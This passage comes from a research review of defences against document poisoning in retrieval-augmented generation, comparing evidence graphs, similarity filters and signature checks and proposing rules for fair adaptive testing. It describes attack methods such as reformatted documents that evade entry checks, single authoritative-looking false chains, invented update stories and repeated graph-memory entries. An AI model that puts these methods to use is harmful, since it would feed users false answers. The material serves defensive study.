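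MIRAGE usually needs far fewer comparisons than its limit. In a sample of 30 questions, it compared an average of 55 to 128 pairs of claims and made up to 24 further checks against counter-evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, generating the answer cost $0.00047 per question when the passages were clean and $0.00026 when they were all false. The second figure is lower because the gate rejected the false passages, so the prompt was shorter. These prices exclude the local NLI computation, and Eletter and colleagues don't report how long it took.

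ReliableRAG does much of its computation offline, extracting and rating triples before any question arrives. It can then reuse the ratings for later questions. But if each text took one call, extraction alone would need more than 5.2 million calls for a collection the size of HotpotQA's. The system could instead process documents when it first retrieves them, but the first question about each subject would then be slow to answer. Either way, it would have to rate new documents as they arrived and might need to revise old ratings when facts changed.

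### Which language models the tests used

Most of the models that wrote answers in these tests are small or date from 2025 or earlier.

| Method or test | Language models include |
|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 |
| TrustRAG | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, GPT-4o |
| MADAM-RAG | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o-mini |
| ReliabilityRAG | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini |
| RADAR | DeepSeek-V3 |
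| ReliableRAG | Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B |
| EG-RAG | GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Ministral-8B |
| MIRAGE | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B |
| Dahal and Xiong | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral-7B |
| Socrates-RAG | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026 to answer questions. Eletter and colleagues used GPT-5.5, but only to check the factuality labels on 600 claims.

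The available comparisons give little reason to assume that being larger or newer is enough to make a model resist false documents. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, Dahal and Xiong found the target in 60 of Llama 3 8B's answers and 57 of Llama 3.1 70B's. With five, the counts were 96 and 95. When all of MIRAGE's passages were false, ordinary RAG scored slightly lower with GPT-5-mini than with the older GPT-4o-mini. The 70B model did do better than the 8B model on passages that were designed to mislead only when combined with genuine evidence, and none of its answers met the strict criterion for needing both the planted passage and the genuine evidence.

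It is also unclear whether stronger models gain more or less from an evidence graph. EG-RAG's gain over ordinary RAG was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, but larger on FaithEval. A stronger model might find contradictions in ordinary text without a graph, or it might make better use of the graph.

The false documents also came from models that are now dated: GPT-4o-mini in MIRAGE, GPT-4o in ReliabilityRAG and GLM-4-Flash in ReliableRAG. An attacker in late 2026 could use a model that writes much better, so retesting the defences with a newer answering model and the same documents would still test them against an outdated attack.

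## Whether the defences hold against an attacker who knows them

In adaptive poisoning, the attacker knows how the defence works and writes the planted documents to get past it. Most published tests instead use documents from an existing attack, often PoisonedRAG, that was not designed to evade the defence being tested.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ contain every set of documents that an attacker could plant within some budget, and let $\mathrm{ASR}(a)$ be the attack success rate for one such set $a$. A test with a fixed attack measures $\mathrm{ASR}(a_0)$ for a single choice $a_0$, but robustness depends on the worst case:

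$$\mathrm{ASR}(a_0) \le \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

A low success rate for the attacks tested does not limit how often the most damaging attack could succeed. For instance, *GuardRAG* (2026) reports average attack success rates between 0.8% and 8.0% on three question sets for one poisoning method. These results are good evidence about the documents tested, but not about documents written to evade GuardRAG. An adaptive test also covers only a few attacks, but it searches for the most damaging ones, so its result should be closer to the maximum success rate. Only a proof, such as RobustRAG's certificate, can give an upper limit, and it applies only to attackers who fit its assumptions.

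### A layered defence that failed

The gap between the two kinds of test can be very large. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer defence that screens each document as it enters the collection, re-ranks the retrieved documents by trust, and compares the answers of three language models from different companies. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1% in a test with PoisonedRAG's documents and the full Natural Questions collection.

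The researchers then tested an attacker who knew about the entry check. This attacker changed only the formatting of the planted documents and needed no access to the retriever. All 500 documents tested passed the entry check. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 62% of questions with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the figures were 85% and 86%. The new formatting weakened the attack on Natural Questions, where the undefended rate had been 79% before the change.

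The other two layers could not compensate because they depended on the same retrieved documents. All three language models read the planted text, so they tended to make the same mistake. Agreement among them reached 0.96 in conditions where the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues had calculated that these layers would work as long as planted documents made up less than half of the retrieved set. The measured limits on three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. They point out that defences against other attacks on machine learning have often failed in the same way when tested against an adaptive attacker.

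### Exchanging the true and planted documents

Defences that use only agreement and contradiction also have a logical limit, whatever the test. Suppose six documents answer "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Three genuine ones name Sam Altman and three planted ones name Tim Cook. Answers in the same group support each other, and every Altman answer contradicts every Cook answer.

If Cook were instead the CEO and the attacker had planted the three Altman documents, the correct answer would be the opposite, but the graph would still have two groups of three documents, with support inside each group and contradiction between them. A defence that uses only the graph would make the same decision in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

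To put this more exactly, let $G$ be the graph and $R(G)$ the set of documents that the defence keeps. If the defence uses only the edges, then renaming the documents renames the ones it keeps and changes nothing else. For any rearrangement $\sigma$ of the documents,

$$R(\sigma(G)) = \sigma(R(G))$$

Let $\sigma$ exchange each genuine document with a planted one. This leaves the graph unchanged, so $\sigma(G) = G$ and $R(G) = \sigma(R(G))$. If the defence keeps a genuine document, it also keeps the planted document that $\sigma$ pairs with it. It can therefore keep all the pairs, some or none, but never the genuine documents alone. Choosing a group at random would be right half the time. Abstaining would avoid a wrong answer but never give the right one. MIRAGE's objective has the same problem when it scores two true claims and two agreeing false ones equally.

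If the groups differ in size, the defence can keep the larger one. With groups of four and two documents, this is right only if the attacker planted the smaller group. The graph has the same shape whichever group was planted, so the choice depends on an assumed limit on how many documents the attacker can plant. In ReliabilityRAG's theorem, that limit is one document in five.

Similar assumptions are much older than RAG. Truth discovery methods, which try to find correct facts among conflicting databases and websites, often assume that sources make their observations independently. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains that this is equivalent to assuming that true reports tend to match while false ones tend to differ. MIRAGE relies on the same assumption, which fails under coordinated poisoning.

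### When agreement looks suspicious

Real graphs are rarely perfectly symmetrical. Genuine documents may differ in detail or cover other subjects, while planted ones stay close to a single claim. A defence can use such differences, but it needs a rule for which pattern indicates an attack.

Li and colleagues designed their defence, CoordGuard, to distrust a tight group of documents that all match the question. For each pair of retrieved documents, it computes

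$$W_{ij} = s_{ij}\,\min(r_i, r_j)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two documents and $r_i$ is the similarity between document $i$ and the question. Taking the minimum means that both documents must match the question for the pair to score highly. CoordGuard rescales these values within the retrieved set, links the pairs with unusually high ones and finds the groups that the links connect. It then scores each group $C$ by

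$$\Phi(C) = \bar{s}(C)\cdot \bar{r}(C)\cdot \log(1 + |C|)$$

where $\bar{s}(C)$ is the average similarity within the group, $\bar{r}(C)$ is its average similarity to the question and $|C|$ is its size. In its strictest mode, CoordGuard always removes the highest-scoring group.

On Natural Questions, CoordGuard reduced attack success from 57.6% to 16.7% of the questions for which the retriever returned a planted passage. However, accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. In 80% of the cases where CoordGuard made an answer worse when there was no attack, the evidence came from a single source, and CoordGuard removed that source's passages as a group. A milder version removes a group only if its score is higher than usual for questions without an attack. It kept accuracy without an attack at 31.5%, but attacks succeeded 33.1% of the time.

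Li and colleagues also tested their own version of SeCon-RAG. It divides the documents into two clusters and keeps the more coherent one, whereas the original filter flags documents near the centre of a cluster. The attack succeeded 40.7% of the time against this version and 15.3% against CoordGuard. Whether to keep or remove the coherent group depends on whether its documents are genuine or planted, and CoordGuard's score indicated this only moderately well. Across seven embedding models, a randomly chosen poisoned question scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one between 66% and 74% of the time.

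### Signals that break the symmetry

A defence needs information that would change if the true and planted documents traded places, or it can't tell them apart. Search rank can provide that information if planted documents tend to rank lower. Parametric knowledge can provide it if the model learned the answer in training, and signatures can provide it if the attacker has no valid key.

A larger graph can also help, because the false claim about Cook conflicts with other records, such as the Apple filing that *Socrates-RAG* could search for. The attacker would also need to plant a false filing and perhaps false news reports about Cook's successor. Each connected fact adds to what the attacker must write, but an attacker who can write all of it restores the symmetry.

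The table gives the signal behind each family of defences, the assumption it needs and the closest its designers came to an adaptive test.

| Family | Signal | Assumption | Adaptive testing by the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity filters (TrustRAG, RAGDefender, CoordGuard) | Closeness of embeddings | The attacker plants several documents, and they are more alike than genuine ones | Yes, with texts varied or selected to evade the filter |
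| Checks against memory (AstuteRAG) | Parametric knowledge | The model knows the current answer | Main tests use ordinary search errors |
| Separate answers (RobustRAG, PRA-RAG) | How many documents or subsets agree | Few documents are planted, and enough genuine ones contain the answer | RobustRAG calculates a bound for any planted text; PRA-RAG uses existing attacks |
| Sentence and claim graphs (EG-RAG, MIRAGE, ArbGraph) | Support and contradiction | False claims support each other less than true ones do | MIRAGE tests independent errors; EG-RAG and ArbGraph use existing question sets |
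| Contradiction graphs (ReliabilityRAG, RADAR) | Contradiction and rank, with support in RADAR | Genuine answers form the dominant consistent group | Partly, with an injected instruction to give both answers |
| Scored chains (ReliableRAG) | A model's rating of each fact | The model recognises false facts | Main tests use one generated document per question |
| Hop checks (HoG-GRAG) | The number of answers at each step | A false answer leaves a gap or a visible alternative | Uses an attack modelled on GRAGPoison |
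| Further search (Socrates-RAG) | A record that settles a disputed premise | The attacker cannot imitate or outrank that record | No |
| Signed sources (RAGShield) | The publisher's identity | The attacker has no valid key and no influence over someone who does | Yes, including signed documents and insider edits |
| Claim audits (Cordon-MAS) | Agreement between sources | The sources are independent | Yes, including documents that support one another |

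Even the tests marked "yes" differ in how demanding they are. Yu and colleagues tried three strategies against Cordon-MAS. One imitated the form of genuine claims, another made several planted documents support each other, and the third mixed weak evidence against the false claim with stronger evidence for it. The second strategy often defeated the audit, so the test exposed a real weakness.

In *RAGSentinel* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the whole algorithm but cannot query the encoder that the defence uses. *RAGuard* (2026), which proposes another layered defence, does not evaluate attacks that use the internals of the retriever or language model. An attacker who could run an exact copy of either system would be stronger than the attackers in these tests.

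Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard against attackers who adapted in several ways. When the attacker wrote less coordinated passages, attack success against CoordGuard rose to 29.0%. When the attacker generated candidates and selected those with lower suspicion scores, it rose from 18.0% to 21.9%. When the attacker also checked each candidate's effect on a language model, attack success rose from 59% to 74% without a defence, but reached only 23% against CoordGuard.

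Li and colleagues also tested planted passages that gave unrelated reasons for the same false answer. This raised the attack's success rate from 55.8% to 67.8% without a defence, but did not clearly change it against CoordGuard (15.1% before and 14.4% after). Each passage still had to match the question, which kept the group together. The results are encouraging, but they did not test an attacker who optimised the documents against the complete defended system, and they used language models with at most nine billion parameters.

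### How well false text can imitate a coherent argument

Reasoning chains and claim graphs favour evidence that fits together. In *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models also favour such evidence when it is false. They borrowed the chain of evidence from criminal law, where each item must be relevant to the case and support the others. For a multi-hop question, they required the text to cover the kind of answer requested, the entities in the question and the relations between them.

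The researchers collected 1,336 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with text that met these conditions, and replaced the correct answers in the text with wrong ones. They then made two incomplete versions of each text, one without key sentences and one with vaguer terms for some of the entities. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer on HotpotQA when it received no irrelevant text.

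| Language model | Complete false chain | Key sentences removed | Entities made vaguer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.1% | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4 | 86.5% | 52.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 78.2% | 76.9% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.8% | 76.9% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 68.9% | 79.1% |

Complete false chains persuaded every model more often than chains with missing sentences, though only slightly more often for Llama-2-13B. Adding irrelevant text made little difference in many cases. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, when three quarters of the context was irrelevant, Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 94.0% of the complete false chains, compared with 46.5% of those with missing sentences.

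Chang and colleagues call this preference a vulnerability, but the comparison doesn't isolate coherence, because removing a sentence also removes information the model needs to reach the wrong answer. The experiment also added irrelevant text rather than contradictory text. It shows that a model will often follow a complete false argument, but not that the model will prefer one to an equally complete true argument.

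*One Shot Dominance* (2025) turned this finding into an attack called AuthChain, which plants one document per question. The document contains every link needed to reach the false answer and is written to appear backed by an authoritative institution. The attack's average success rate over six language models was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. These rates were 21.7 to 36.7 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's when PoisonedRAG was also limited to one document. AuthChain's text was also more natural, with an average perplexity of 33.4 against 69.9 for PoisonedRAG.

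An attack of this kind gives similarity filters little to detect because it uses a single document. ReliableRAG can draw a whole chain from that document if its credibility model accepts each false fact. A contradiction graph should reject the document if several genuine ones give the right answer, but on a multi-hop question there may be no genuine document that gives the answer alone. *One Shot Dominance* reports that AuthChain evaded AstuteRAG and InstructRAG better than earlier attacks did, but neither defence builds an evidence graph.

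A claim of authority in a document's text can affect a defence that asks a language model which source seems more reliable, because the model may have only the document's own description of its source. The claim should have no effect on a defence that checks signatures.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also used one document per question in *ToxicRAG*. Each document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that supposedly made it obsolete and claims that several authorities now accept the new one. The attack's success rate ranged from 61% to 91% across three question sets and four language models. It was 0 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the best rival attack, from a group that included AuthChain.

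These rates come from very small collections. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, although the full collection has 2.7 million. The index therefore held, on average, little more than one genuine passage per question alongside the planted document, which is hardly enough to form a consistent majority. They leave controlled tests of defences to future work.

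A story that acknowledges the old answer and then announces a change could still cause trouble for a graph of sentences. The sentence acknowledging the old answer agrees with genuine documents, so it can gain support from them. The sentence announcing the change, like GRAGPoison's text, need not contradict a genuine statement about the past. A defence would have to compare the current answers and check whether the reported events happened, but the genuine documents may not mention events that never took place.

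### Repetition in a shared graph

The attacks described so far add false text that the model reads. In a stored graph, an attacker can also change which true facts the model receives. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies this in graph memories, which store what an AI agent has learned as connected records. Several people, programs or agents may be allowed to write to the same memory.

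Graphiti, one of the systems tested, can rank facts by how often its records mention them. The researchers added repeated entries for a few of another user's true facts, which moved those facts up the ranking and displaced the ones needed for the answer. This made 70% of 66 previously correct answers wrong. Checking who wrote each selected record would not have detected the attack, because every record the agent read was authentic.

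The researchers describe when such a change can succeed. A memory selects the records with the highest scores, so another writer can get the next record selected only by raising its score by more than its distance from the cutoff. For memories that rank records by following connections, the researchers calculated this from the unmodified graph. Predictions recorded before they attacked a new graph ranked vulnerable questions above the others almost perfectly (an area under the ROC curve of 0.99).

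Discarding every selected record close to a suspicious connection also removes genuine records. In one test of this rule, the correct record survived for only 17% of attacked questions, compared with 50% without a defence. Fei and colleagues instead propose an own-records rule, under which a writer's connections affect the ranking only where they touch that writer's own records. In the Graphiti test, this rule preserved 65 of the 66 correct answers. In a conversation memory with two writers, it caused no loss of relevant records, whereas blocking the other writer entirely reduced recall by 17.9 points.

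Evidence graphs that count support have a similar weakness, since extra entries can raise a claim's score. The own-records rule is harder to apply to the open web because the system must know who wrote each entry, and someone who publishes under ten names may look like ten writers. Even in a memory with verified writers, the rule limits a writer's influence over other people's records but does not show whether their own records are true.

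### What an adaptive attack costs

Shen and colleagues reply that an attacker would struggle to plant many high-ranked documents, which is also why they trust search rank. They assume that $k'$ is much smaller than $k$, and state that otherwise no defence can be both accurate and robust. The exchange argument leads to a similar conclusion for defences that use only agreement and contradiction.

Some evidence suggests that retrieval makes the attack harder. In their main test, Li and colleagues put the planted passages directly into the pool from which the retriever selected. When they put the passages in the full collection instead, so that the passages first had to reach the pool, the share of questions with at least one planted passage retrieved fell from 94.1% to 76.6%. The share where most of the retrieved passages were planted fell from 52.9% to 19.9%. But when at least one planted passage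 was retrieved and no defence was used, the attack still succeeded on 51.3% of questions. Stricter retrieval therefore helped mainly by excluding planted passages, and those that remained were nearly as effective as before.

An ordinary document collection may offer less protection than a search engine. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) tested a check that examines each new document separately before admitting it to a collection of 100,000. The attacker planted ten documents per question, and all ten passed the check and took all ten places in the retrieved set. The language model then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets, compared with 0% without the attack. The claim was a meaningless code that neither the model's knowledge nor any genuine document would have suggested, so its appearance in the output can be attributed to the attack. The model might repeat a real false claim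 less often, because its own knowledge or genuine documents could contradict it.

Kim and colleagues add that ordinary monitoring can more easily detect very large attacks, such as those that plant a hundred documents for every genuine one. AuthChain and ToxicRAG weaken this argument because they need only one document per question.

A different reply is that an attacker may be unable to satisfy several checks at once. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the planted documents, the attacker's problem is

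$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_n} \Pr(\text{target answer}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(d_1,\dots,d_n) \le t_j \ \text{ for each check } j$$

where $g_j$ is a suspicion score and $t_j$ is the highest score that the check allows. Provided that it doesn't remove genuine documents, an additional check can only lower the maximum or leave it unchanged. How much it lowers the maximum depends on whether its demands conflict with the others.

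Planted documents have to match the question to be retrieved, which tends to make them similar to one another, but they have to be dissimilar to get past a similarity filter. This conflict may explain why attackers who selected passages with low suspicion scores reduced CoordGuard's average score only from 0.86 to 0.81. It is also consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that minimising the similarity of planted texts did not defeat RAGDefender.

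A clear, relevant document that repeats the false claim can pass a relevance check, support other planted documents and persuade a language model that compares sources, so combining these checks makes an attack only a little harder. TriShieldRAG's re-ranking and model vote failed together for a related reason. A signature check is different because persuasive writing does not help an attacker forge a signature. Layered defences are therefore more likely to help if at least one layer depends on something outside the documents' text.

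### Designing a fair adaptive test

Current results do not show how well most evidence graphs would withstand an adaptive attacker. A test of this has to specify what the attacker knows, how much the attacker can do and which outcomes count as success.

Tests of the defence should assume that the attacker knows its algorithm, prompts and thresholds, following Kerckhoffs' principle. If the retriever, NLI model and language model are public, the attacker should also have working copies of them. The attacker should not have private keys or the right to edit trusted records, because the defence openly depends on keeping these from attackers. Testing a less informed attacker as well would show how much of the protection comes from secrecy.

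The researchers should fix the attacker's budget: the number and length of the planted documents, the number of trial questions the attacker can ask, and the computing time for optimisation. They should add the documents to the collection, not directly to the retrieved set. Testing with one planted document, with enough to make up a minority of the retrieved set, and with enough to fill it would show where the defence begins to fail. At each level, they should report how many documents they planted and how many of those the system retrieved.

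Evaluations should sort every answer into one of four groups: correct, the attacker's answer, another wrong answer or a refusal. This separates protection from mere refusal and shows whether removing planted documents restores the correct answer. When Li and colleagues applied CoordGuard to questions on which the undefended system had given the attacker's answer, 12.2% of the new answers still contained it, only 21.0% contained the correct answer, and 60.8% contained neither. Evaluations should also report accuracy on clean questions alongside these figures.

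**Controls.** Several comparisons help to explain the result:

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Adapted documents without the defence | Whether the attack still works after the changes made to evade detection |
| A fixed attack with the defence | How much the attacker gains by adapting |
| No planted documents | How often the target answer appears anyway |
| Genuine documents that agree closely | Whether the defence mistakes ordinary agreement for an attack |
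| Genuine reports of a recent change | Whether the defence rejects updates |
| Each layer separately and in combination | Which parts provide the protection |
| The same documents with the true and false answers exchanged | Whether the defence uses anything beyond agreement and contradiction |

Target answers can appear by chance, so the comparison with no planted documents matters. When Li and colleagues varied only the number of planted passages, the undefended system gave the target answer to 6.4% of questions with none, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three. CoordGuard did worst with one passage, at 21.3%, compared with 6.7% for two and 8.1% for three, so a test that used only three passages would have missed its main weakness.

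Swapping the true and false answers requires invented facts, so that the model has no relevant memory. For each question, the researchers would prepare one case in which the first group of documents is genuine and another in which the second group is. The documents would stay the same, and only the outside evidence, such as a signature or an official record, would change. A defence that relied on agreement alone could answer at most one case in each pair correctly, or 50% overall. A score well above 50% would show that the defence was using the outside evidence.

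*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* follows several of these practices. Its author registered ten hypotheses before the first attack and tested all eight combinations of three defensive layers three times each. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. The adaptive attacker gained nothing, but in every combination that included the citation check, the system refused between 69% and 80% of the attacked questions, which left few answers for the attacker to change. The tests also covered only one system and one language model.

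The number of questions limits what even a well-designed test can show. If an attack fails on all 100 questions in a random sample, its true success rate could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The attacker should develop the attack on separate questions, so that a high success rate doesn't just reflect many attempts on the test questions. Publishing the defence's code and the attacker's budget would let other researchers try to find a stronger attack.
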